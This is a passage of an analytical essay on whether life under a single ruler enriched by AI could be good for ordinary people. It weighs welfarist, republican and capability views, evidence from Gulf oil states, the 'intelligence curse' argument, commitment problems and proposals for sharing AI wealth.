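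Welfarism is the view that how good a situation is depends only on how well people's lives go for them. A welfarist doesn't ask who gave the potter her flat or whether she had any influence over the decision. What matters is her well-being, and the answer depends on what well-being consists of. Derek Parfit set out three main accounts in *Reasons and Persons* (1984):

- If well-being consists of pleasant experience, she is doing extremely well.
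- If it consists of getting what you want, she is doing well unless she wants a say in how the country is run.
- If some things are good for people whether or not they want them, she may be missing something, because self-government could be one of those things.

So even a welfarist could say that her lack of political freedom makes her life worse. To defend her situation fully, a welfarist has to hold that political freedom isn't part of well-being, or that her comforts more than make up for losing it.

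### Pettit and the kind master

In the philosopher Philip Pettit's view, the potter isn't free, however kind the ruler is. Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) defines freedom as non-domination. One person dominates another by having the power to interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, which means without having to take that person's interests or opinions into account. Having the power is enough, so a slave whose master never gives an order is still unfree.

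Pettit developed this account against the more familiar idea that people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with them. Isaiah Berlin, who defended a version of that idea in 1958, accepted that a liberal-minded despot could allow his subjects a lot of freedom. By Berlin's standard, the potter is free in most of her daily life.

Pettit often uses the example of Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband Torvald adores her and lets her do almost anything she likes, though he forbids her to eat macaroons. Under nineteenth-century law he could forbid far more. Everything Nora does depends on his permission, and she has to keep him in a good mood.

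Domination of this kind can affect the potter's behaviour even if the ruler never acts. She might praise a bad policy at dinner or avoid a friend whom officials dislike, perhaps without noticing. Pettit suggests that people have enough protection if they could look others in the eye without fear or deference. The potter could hardly do this with an official who could close her account.

Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer object that freedom depends on how likely interference is. If the chance that the ruler will ever harm the potter is one in a million, they see little reason to call her much less free than a citizen of a democracy, who also faces some small risk. Pettit replies that, on this view, people could make themselves free by flattering their masters. If the potter praised the ruler so skilfully that he never thought of hurting her, the risk would fall, but she would still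 be at his mercy.

This is a good reply about freedom, but it doesn't show how much this kind of freedom is worth. The potter might agree that she is dominated and still prefer her life to that of a free citizen who can't afford insulin. Separately, Thomas Simpson (2017) argues that even in a democracy, a large enough group of citizens could combine to take away a minority's rights. Courts and a free press make this harder but can't rule it out. Non-domination therefore seems to come in degrees, and on any reasonable scale the potter has very little of it.

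### Sen on silence and famine

The economist Amartya Sen judges lives by what people are able to do and be, which he calls their capabilities. He compares a person who is fasting with one who is starving. Both go without food, but the first could eat. In the same way, a Dane who never bothers to vote and the potter who can't may spend an election year identically, but the Dane has an option the potter lacks. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), Sen treats political freedom as part of a good life, whether or not it also makes people richer.

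He also distrusts contentment as a measure of well-being. People who have been deprived for a long time often learn to want only what they can get, and take pleasure in small mercies. This is a reason to be cautious about migrant labourers' happiness scores in particular. It applies less clearly to the potter, who has had plenty of everything except political freedom. If she says she doesn't miss having a say, she might have given up hoping for one, or she might just care more about pottery. Dismissing her answer too readily would also mean ignoring her view of her own life.

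Sen's second reason for valuing political freedom is that it protects people. He observed that no substantial famine had ever struck an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Newspapers report hunger early, and a government that faces elections has a strong reason to respond. Famines are also fairly cheap to prevent, because they rarely threaten more than a tenth of the population, and replacing the income those people lose usually takes a small share of national income. Rulers have nevertheless let famines happen, which suggests that low cost alone isn't enough to make them act. An honest AI adviser might give rulers the information that a free press provides, but not the pressure to act on it.

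Democracies are better at preventing famines than slower harms. Jean Drèze and Sen (1989) calculated that because India's ordinary death rate was higher than China's, India had more extra deaths every eight years than China had in its entire great famine. China had put more effort into basic health care and schooling. India had elections and newspapers, but most of these deaths never made the news. A welfarist choosing between the two systems on these figures could reasonably have chosen China's after the famine, but would have had no way of knowing that another famine wouldn't come.

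### The welfarist reply

Welfarists can reply to Pettit and Sen that the potter would gain little from a vote. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2012) estimated that an American had, on average, about a 1 in 60 million chance of casting the deciding vote in the 2008 presidential election. If the potter traded her income for such a vote, she would give up something she enjoys every day for almost no influence.

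That comparison leaves out the votes of everyone else. An elected government has to worry about millions of voters, and this protects each of them even though no single vote matters. The potter should compare living under a ruler who needs nobody's vote with living under a government that needs many.

Her choice then depends on how secure her comforts are. Suppose she values a year of her life at 100 under the ruler, 60 in a less wealthy democracy, and nothing after the ruler cuts her off. Over 50 years, the democracy gives her 3,000. If the ruler has a 1 per cent chance each year of cutting her off for good, her expected total under the ruler is about 3,900. If the annual risk is 5 per cent, it is about 1,750.

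With these invented values, the two lives are equally good at an annual risk of about 2.2 per cent. Kuwait happens to have withdrawn citizenship at about that rate since March 2024, counting only the cases in published decrees. A purge may not continue for decades, and most people who lose their citizenship don't lose everything. Still, it isn't clear that Gulf citizens have the *secure* comfort that a welfarist might defend.

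The advocate who thinks a single AI-equipped ruler would very probably govern well gives a more optimistic version of the reply. He argues that a physically safe ruler will still want admiration, and that the simplest way to get it is to give people what they want. The ruler could even have the AI make everyone admire him, which the advocate says needn't do much harm in itself. If the ruler wanted people to behave better, the AI could make good behaviour more enjoyable instead of punishing bad behaviour.

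One critic answers that this amounts to telling people their lives will be much better if they do what the ruler demands. Pettit would agree, since a reward that only one person can grant or withhold gives that person power over everyone who wants it. Engineered admiration is a problem for welfarists too. If the AI changes what the potter thinks of the ruler, her approval is no longer evidence that he treats her well, so nobody could use a survey to find out whether he does.

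### Bearable, good and just

Calling life under such a ruler "fine" could mean several things. The most modest claim is that it is bearable, so that most people would rather keep living that way than risk much to change it. The surveys support this claim for many people in the Gulf. Millions of migrants have also chosen to go there, which supports it too, though they may have been choosing the better of two bad options.

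A stronger claim is that such a life is good. John Stuart Mill doubted this in 1861, when he imagined a despot of superhuman ability managing all the affairs of a passive people. He thought that even if the despot governed perfectly, people with no part in public decisions would lose the habit of thinking seriously about them, and their minds would narrow. The potter could reply that she thinks hard about her craft and that plenty of voters never think about politics. Mill's worry seems more serious for a whole society over several generations than for one contented person, because a people that had lost the habit might not notice when the ruler began to govern badly.

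Someone who lives well can still have a legitimate complaint about how others treat her, so whether the rule is just is a separate question. John Rawls, in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), describes "benevolent absolutisms", which respect most human rights but give their people no meaningful part in political decisions, and he does not count them as well-ordered societies. He accepts some societies without Western-style democracy as decent, provided that the government consults its people, lets them dissent and answers them seriously. The potter's ruler does none of this, however generous he is. Richard Arneson (2004) disagrees with this approach. He holds that nobody has a basic right to a share of political power, and that the just system is whichever produces the best results over time.

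Even Arneson's standard would require counting the results for everyone. If the potter has a neighbour who sleeps eight to a room and faces deportation for complaining, a welfarist has to give his life as much weight as hers. In a country like Qatar or the UAE, there would be several people in his legal position for every one in hers.

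## How far the evidence from oil states applies to AI wealth

No existing government depends on income from AI, so oil states are the nearest comparison. But they differ from a future AI state in ways that could change how a ruler treats people. The table compares oil wealth with AI wealth, assuming that AI and robots eventually do nearly all work and that the income reaches the ruler.

| Feature | Oil | AI | Effect of the difference on ordinary people |
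|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the surplus | About $8,000 a head in Oman | Possibly many times larger | Better |
| Price of services | Schools and clinics need many trained staff | Teaching and diagnosis may become very cheap | Better |
| Need for workers | Few in oil, many in the rest of the economy | Few or none anywhere | Worse |
| Need for soldiers | The ruler relies on people who may refuse orders | Machines might replace them | Worse |
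| Danger of revolt | Has pushed some rulers to provide welfare | Slight, if machines guard the ruler | Disputed |
| Cost of surveillance | High, because people do the watching | Low | Worse |
| Risk of running out | Reserves shrink and prices collapse | No reserves to exhaust | Mixed |
| Rivalry between states | Welfare rarely costs a state its oil | Welfare competes with spending on better AI | Worse |
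| Ability to leave | People can sell their work abroad | Work may lose its value abroad too | Worse |

A large enough surplus could outweigh several of the other rows, so counting rows would be misleading. The size of the surplus is also uncertain. Gulf oil is cheap to pump, while AI companies spend heavily on chips and electricity, so a dollar of AI revenue may leave a ruler with less to spend than a dollar of oil revenue.

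AI could reduce the need for workers more than oil does. The oil industry employs few people, but most residents of an oil state still do work that somebody wants. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers AI that could automate every essential task and so replace human thinking instead of making it more productive. In that case, wages would gradually stop being most people's main source of income. According to the paper, physical work may take longer to automate than mental work. A ruler would then still need builders and nurses for some years after office workers had become unnecessary.

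AI could also disrupt government employment, the main way Gulf rulers share their wealth. Essaid (2026), in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*, reports on a partnership with OpenAI in Abu Dhabi, which plans to make AI agents part of its government workforce. If software does the clerks' work, the ruler can still choose whether to keep paying them or dismiss them.

People who dislike their treatment in an oil state can sometimes leave and work elsewhere. Employers also have to compete for workers, as when migrants' pay rose in the UAE after the government let them change jobs. If AI made people's work worthless in every country, they would have nothing to offer a new employer, and other governments would have less reason to admit them.

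### When surveillance is cheaper than welfare

Some of these features work against each other. In the earlier example, a ruler collects $1 billion a year and faces a 30 per cent chance of overthrow. A $100 million welfare programme would cut that chance to 10 per cent and leave the ruler with an expected $810 million.

Now suppose AI surveillance would reduce the risk by the same amount for $20 million. The ruler's expected income would be $882 million, so surveillance is the better purchase. If welfare would then remove two-thirds of the remaining risk, adding it would lower expected income to about $851 million, so the ruler would buy the surveillance and not fund schools.

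A ruler with $100 billion a year would buy both welfare and surveillance, because it is worth spending another $100 million to reduce a 10 per cent chance of losing that much. Welfare would stop being worth its price only if surveillance pushed the risk of overthrow below about 0.15 per cent. Great wealth makes a ruler willing to pay for smaller reductions in risk, while good surveillance leaves less risk to reduce. How ordinary people fare depends on whether the ruler's wealth grows faster than surveillance improves, and we can't learn that from the history of oil states.

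### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect surveillance and automation to win. They think artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, will resemble oil more than the steam engine. It takes immense capital to develop, a few companies and states will probably control it, and whoever controls it won't need many people to earn money from it.

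Drago and Laine argue that powerful institutions look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten an institution's hold on power by voting or rebelling. In their account, AGI would remove the financial reason first. Companies would stop hiring junior staff, then replace more senior staff, and competition would force reluctant firms to follow. As wages disappeared, governments would come to rely on taxing AI companies. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average OECD country, a group of mostly rich democracies. Saudi Arabia gets about 75 per cent of its revenue from oil. Drago and Laine would treat a rise in the corporate tax share towards levels like that as a sign that the curse was taking hold.

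A government in that position would gain nothing financially from schools. Some people object that parents will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine reply that parents would have no wages to pay them with, and that the state would have no reason to pay instead. The owners of AI would not need the public as customers either, because they could trade land, energy and computing power with one another.

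Their evidence from resource-rich countries is weaker than the mechanism. They cite the Democratic Republic of Congo, where an estimated 73.5 per cent of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024 despite minerals in the ground worth over $24 trillion. But unmined minerals bring in no revenue, and the country has also suffered long wars, so its poverty doesn't show how a rich government behaves. They also say resource-rich states do worse than more diversified ones at raising living standards, but that finding depends heavily on which countries researchers compare them with.

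Drago and Laine also use Eibl and Hertog's comparison of Oman with Equatorial Guinea, including its mortality figures, which appear to be mislabelled. They take it to show that oil wealth can lead to a welfare state or to misery, and they accept that a serious threat of revolution helps explain Oman's outcome. They give three reasons not to rely on such threats under AI.

A threat to a ruler leaves the underlying incentive in place. Apart from security, a frightened ruler still gains nothing from healthy subjects and would neglect them if it were safe. This made little practical difference to an Omani child who got vaccinated in 1975, but it matters if the ruler stops being afraid.

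Drago and Laine also expect concessions to be unstable, because a government that has bought peace with welfare can always return to repression. The Gulf record is mixed. Oman kept its schools and clinics for decades after the rebels had gone, whereas Saudi Arabia took back some of its concessions within a few years. But even Oman's government could never be certain that a new movement wouldn't form.

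Drago and Laine's remaining objection is that AI would strengthen the state so much that revolt would stop being a danger. Governments could detect nearly every major threat early, and cheap, effective drones could defeat an armed uprising. This forecast is plausible. Rebels can buy cheap drones too, but a government that controlled the largest data centres would probably have better drones and far better information. If the forecast is correct, rulers would no longer face the threat of revolt, which was the one force that reliably improved welfare in Eibl and Hertog's threatened oil states. They conclude that a country probably has to be a democracy to escape the curse.

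They also argue that because oil reserves run out, oil states have some reason to develop other industries and the people to work in them. Saudi Arabia, for example, has tried to reform its treatment of women while trying to diversify its economy. A ruler with AI would have less reason to make such changes, because AI has no reserves to exhaust. Lasting income could also protect people from budget crises like those that led Gulf governments to cut benefits after 2014. But AI income isn't perfectly safe, because chips wear out, a rival may build a better system, and a country that rents its AI from a foreign company could lose access to it.

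### What remains when the threat is gone

Advocates of the affordability argument draw the opposite conclusion from the same prospect. They think the conduct of past rulers predicts little about a ruler who cannot be deposed, because every past ruler knew they could be.

The two sides agree that the population would lose its power to threaten the ruler and most of its value as a workforce. They disagree about what would decide the ruler's behaviour after that. Drago and Laine assume that institutions mostly follow incentives, so that without incentives people could at best hope for charity. The advocates assume that charity would be plentiful because it would cost the ruler so little.

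Oil states can't settle how a ruler who faced no threat would treat his people, because all their rulers have faced some threat. They do show what happens when a threat rises or falls within the ordinary range, and that evidence favours the incentive argument. Obiang came fairly close to being free of mass opposition and neglected his people, while Niyazov gave households free gas without anyone forcing him to. But Obiang had to worry about mercenaries, and both men depended on security chiefs who could have turned on them.

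The advocates' inference also weakens their own case. If the behaviour of insecure rulers is a poor guide, then Qaboos's hospitals and Kuwait's salaries are as uninformative as Equatorial Guinea's neglected clinics. The optimistic case then has to rest on psychology, where the evidence is indirect. Drago and Laine's prediction also depends on rulers wanting almost nothing for other people, which their theory of incentives doesn't show.

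If a ruler's wishes would decide everything once the threat had gone, people have good reason to secure what they can beforehand.

### Norway had its institutions first

Norway is the usual example of a country that handled oil well. In 1990 it set up a fund to invest its petroleum revenue. The fund now holds well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen, according to Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* The money pays for public services, and the country ranks near the top of international tables for human development and happiness.

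The economist Steinar Holden, a former adviser to Norway's finance ministry, has cautioned other countries about copying Norway. As Drago and Laine report, he points out that the country had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, long before it found oil. It already had a capable civil service with little corruption, working courts, and a press that scrutinised all of them.

We can't tell from one country which of these advantages mattered, or whether any did. Drago and Laine also cite a broader study by Masi and Ricciuti (2019), which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic avoided this decline. So it seems to matter whether democracy comes before the oil.

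Kuwait's example suggests that saving the money isn't enough. Its fund of roughly $1 trillion comes to about $670,000 per citizen, much more than Norway's. Yet Kuwait's ruler suspended parliament and withdrew citizenship from tens of thousands of people. A Norwegian government that tried either would face courts and voters.

Norway is a poor test of AI wealth in one respect. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of the state's revenue, so the government still depends heavily on people who work and pay tax. Its institutions survived a windfall that left voters economically useful, which doesn't show whether they would survive one that made voters' work unnecessary. A country already under small-coalition rule also can't build up a century of democratic history before the AI money arrives, so its people would have to rely on the ruler's promises.

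### Why a ruler's promise may be worthless

A ruler under threat can promise anything, but once the threat passes there may be nothing to make the ruler keep the promise. Economists call this a commitment problem. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) describes it, drawing on work by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. Chances to revolt are temporary, so people discount any promise the ruler would have to keep after the chance has gone.

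A hypothetical two-year example shows why this can also hurt the ruler. The ruler will collect 100 each year. People can overthrow the ruler this year, but automated policing will make that impossible next year. A revolt would succeed, but the damage would leave people with only 60 each year, or 120 in total.

To prevent the revolt, the ruler has to offer people at least 120, but can hand over at most 100 this year. Promising another 20 next year doesn't help, because everyone knows the ruler will be safe by then and can keep everything. So people revolt, the ruler gets nothing, and the fighting destroys 80 of the 200 the two sides could have shared. If the ruler could make a binding promise of slightly more than 60 a year, people would accept it and the ruler would keep almost 80.

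Expected AI growth makes the problem much worse. Suppose the ruler's income will be 100 this year and 10,000 next year. A successful revolt now would give people 60 this year and 6,000 next year, and the ruler can't match that with a payment from this year's 100. If the ruler could make a binding promise, he could give them slightly more than 6,060 over the two years and still keep about 4,000. Without a binding promise, nearly all the wealth arrives after people have lost the power to demand a share. If they didn't see this in time, they would get only what the ruler chose to give.

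Real revolts are much less certain to succeed, and people who fear a massacre may accept far less than 6,060. A smaller amount could therefore keep the peace, but the promise would be no more believable.

The traditional solution is to change who holds power, so that the ruler can't easily break the deal. Rulers have extended the vote, written social rights into constitutions, and set up benefits that rise automatically in a recession. *Crisis without Collapse* describes the welfare state as "a commitment technology", but adds that keeping it in place takes political work.

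These measures bind a ruler only while breaking them is risky. A ruler who cancels an election risks strikes, and soldiers may refuse to fire on the crowds. If AI removes both risks, a constitution protects people no better than the earlier promise did. AI that enforced the law even against the ruler might restore the protection, as Christiano's argument about reliable machines implies. But the ruler would have to give up the power to override the AI while people could still insist on this, and someone else would need to check that no override remained.

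### Which benefits could people defend?

The form of a benefit also affects how easily a ruler can take it away. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026), a newsletter article from the research organisation Epoch AI, sorts proposals for sharing AI wealth mainly by how much control they give people over the machines and companies that produce it. The table applies these options to a country under small-coalition rule.

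| Option | What people would hold | How the ruler could end it | What people could do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income: regular cash for everyone | A claim to the next payment | Stop paying | Protest |
| Basic services: free housing, food, care and so on | Permission to use them | Close them, or bar individuals | Protest |
| Sovereign wealth fund: the state owns the assets and shares the returns | An indirect claim through the state | Keep the returns | Protest |
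| Personal capital: shares in people's own names | Legal title | Confiscate the shares or tax away the dividends | Sue, or hold assets abroad |
| Personal capital with kill switches | Title, and a device that stops the machines | Seize or disable the devices | Shut the machines down |

Trammell and Ho rank a wealth fund above a basic income because the fund lets the state steer companies as a shareholder as well as through laws. This helps citizens who control the state. Under small-coalition rule, the fund would give the ruler more control over companies without giving the population any.

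How well a public AI fund serves citizens depends heavily on the institutions around it. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI* reports that the US senator proposed a bill in June 2026 requiring leading AI companies to hand over half their stock to a public fund. The fund would be worth about $7 trillion and pay each American more than $1,000 a year. A commission of seven, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, could use the fund's votes to block harmful decisions. In a country without an independent senate, the ruler would choose the commissioners alone.

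Personal shares, especially in foreign companies, are harder for a ruler to take away than a monthly payment, because the ruler has to seize something people already own. People could buy shares out of a basic income, but Trammell and Ho point out that many might save too little because they trusted the payments to continue. Share ownership also depends on a register and a court recognising it, and a ruler who can cancel someone's citizenship without appeal could probably cancel their shareholding too.

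Kill switches could replace strikes by letting people who no longer have any labour to withhold shut down the machines instead. Trammell and Ho offer this as an extreme illustration and acknowledge the immense risks of fitting vital infrastructure with such devices. Abundance itself would also weaken the threat of a shutdown, because a ruler whose economy had grown a hundredfold could lose 99 per cent of its output and still have as much as before the boom. A shutdown would frighten such a ruler only if it stopped the machines that kept the regime safe, and the ruler would be least willing to fit switches to those machines.

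Trammell and Ho also describe an arrangement that involves no policy, in which robot owners give everyone else a gift every year as a condition of continuing to cooperate with one another. A shock or a new bargain among the owners could end it. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who recommends relying on it.

However, they don't think neglect is inevitable. Nearly every developed country makes large payments to people whose labour employers value little, such as the elderly and the severely disabled. These payments show that money doesn't go only to the productive, but most of these countries are democracies in which pensioners vote and workers expect to grow old. Gulf citizens are a closer parallel to people living on AI wealth under small-coalition rule. Many are paid more than their work is worth, and their rulers have shown that they can stop paying.

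### How much the state would need to collect

Trammell and Ho leave aside how governments would raise the money. Nayebi (2026), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, models that part of the problem. He asks how productive AI must become before a government can fund a transfer worth 11 per cent of GDP, roughly $12,000 a year for each American adult. His answer depends on *public capture*, the share of AI income that the state obtains through taxes, ownership or other means. In condensed form, the threshold is

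γ* = [b / (Θ(1 − c)D)]^0.66

Here γ* is how productive AI must be on the tasks it can automate, as a multiple of the productivity of automation without AI. b is the transfer as a share of GDP, Θ is public capture, and c is the share of AI income spent on running costs. D stands for the other conditions, including how many tasks machines can do.

Nayebi sets running costs at 60 per cent. If the state captures 14.5 per cent of the proceeds, a share based on what American companies actually pay in federal tax, AI must be 5.6 times as productive. The required multiple falls to 3.2 if the state captures a third, and rises to 7.7 at the UAE's 9 per cent corporate tax rate. On these figures, a government could make up for much weaker AI by collecting a larger share.

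The exact multiples fail a simple check. A state that captures 14.5 per cent of AI income after running costs of 60 per cent keeps 5.8 per cent of the total. To fund a transfer of 11 per cent of GDP, AI income would have to be 1.9 times GDP. That is impossible because AI income is part of GDP, so no level of AI capability would be enough at that rate of capture. Even if machines earned all the income in the economy, the state would need to capture at least 27.5 per cent. The model's output equation is also a problem because, with Nayebi's values, output falls as AI improves if capital and labour stay the same. The model is therefore of little use for studying abundance, though the accounting supports his point about public capture even more strongly than his own argument does.

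Capability matters more for a transfer fixed in dollars. If American output per adult grew a hundredfold, a $12,000 transfer would fall from 11 per cent of GDP to 0.11 per cent, and a state with the same costs could fund it by capturing less than 0.3 per cent of AI income. People would be comfortable by present standards but far poorer than the owners.

Nayebi warns that the tax rate understates what Abu Dhabi can collect, because the emirate also owns large investment funds, including Mubadala and ADIA. He treats these funds, like Norway's, as a route to public capture. Under small-coalition rule, however, public capture doesn't ensure that the population receives the income. A ruler who owned every machine would have complete capture in the model's terms, and the population might still get nothing. To pay out 11 per cent of GDP after the same running costs, the ruler would have to pass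 on 27.5 per cent of the net income, far more than the 1 per cent that advocates usually imagine.

### Was anyone sharing AI income in late 2026?

By November 2026, no small-coalition government was known to be paying its people out of AI revenue. The UAE had some of the most visible plans for AI. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026) covers new deals between Abu Dhabi and the company. According to Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government*, they concern government services, energy, investment and education. Abu Dhabi wants to run the world's first fully "AI-native" government, but so far it has a single pilot, which helps officials check food imports but leaves the final decisions to them.

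The UAE was giving away some AI services. Khaleej Times' *UAE announces free Google Gemini subscription plan for university students* (2026) reports that registered students aged 18 or over could get a Google AI plan, normally paid, free for a year. The National's *Abu Dhabi launches major training programme to teach AI skills* (2026) describes training for citizens, other residents and government employees. Gulf benefits don't usually include foreigners, and including them here fits the idea that rulers exclude fewer people when serving an extra user costs little.

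But both schemes aim to produce skilled workers, so they fit the older explanation that governments invest in people whose work they need. Such schemes also aren't specific to the UAE's form of government, since Malta, a democracy, has a similar one. TechRadar's *OpenAI is giving everyone in this country free access to ChatGPT Plus* reports that Malta arranged a free year of ChatGPT Plus, which normally costs $20 a month, for people who complete a short university course. The companies gain future customers in both countries.

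The UAE's rulers don't yet have a fortune from AI, so the absence of an AI dividend is weak evidence about whether they would share one. In the November deals, Abu Dhabi was mainly OpenAI's customer, and one agreement was for Abu Dhabi's national oil company to use OpenAI's models.
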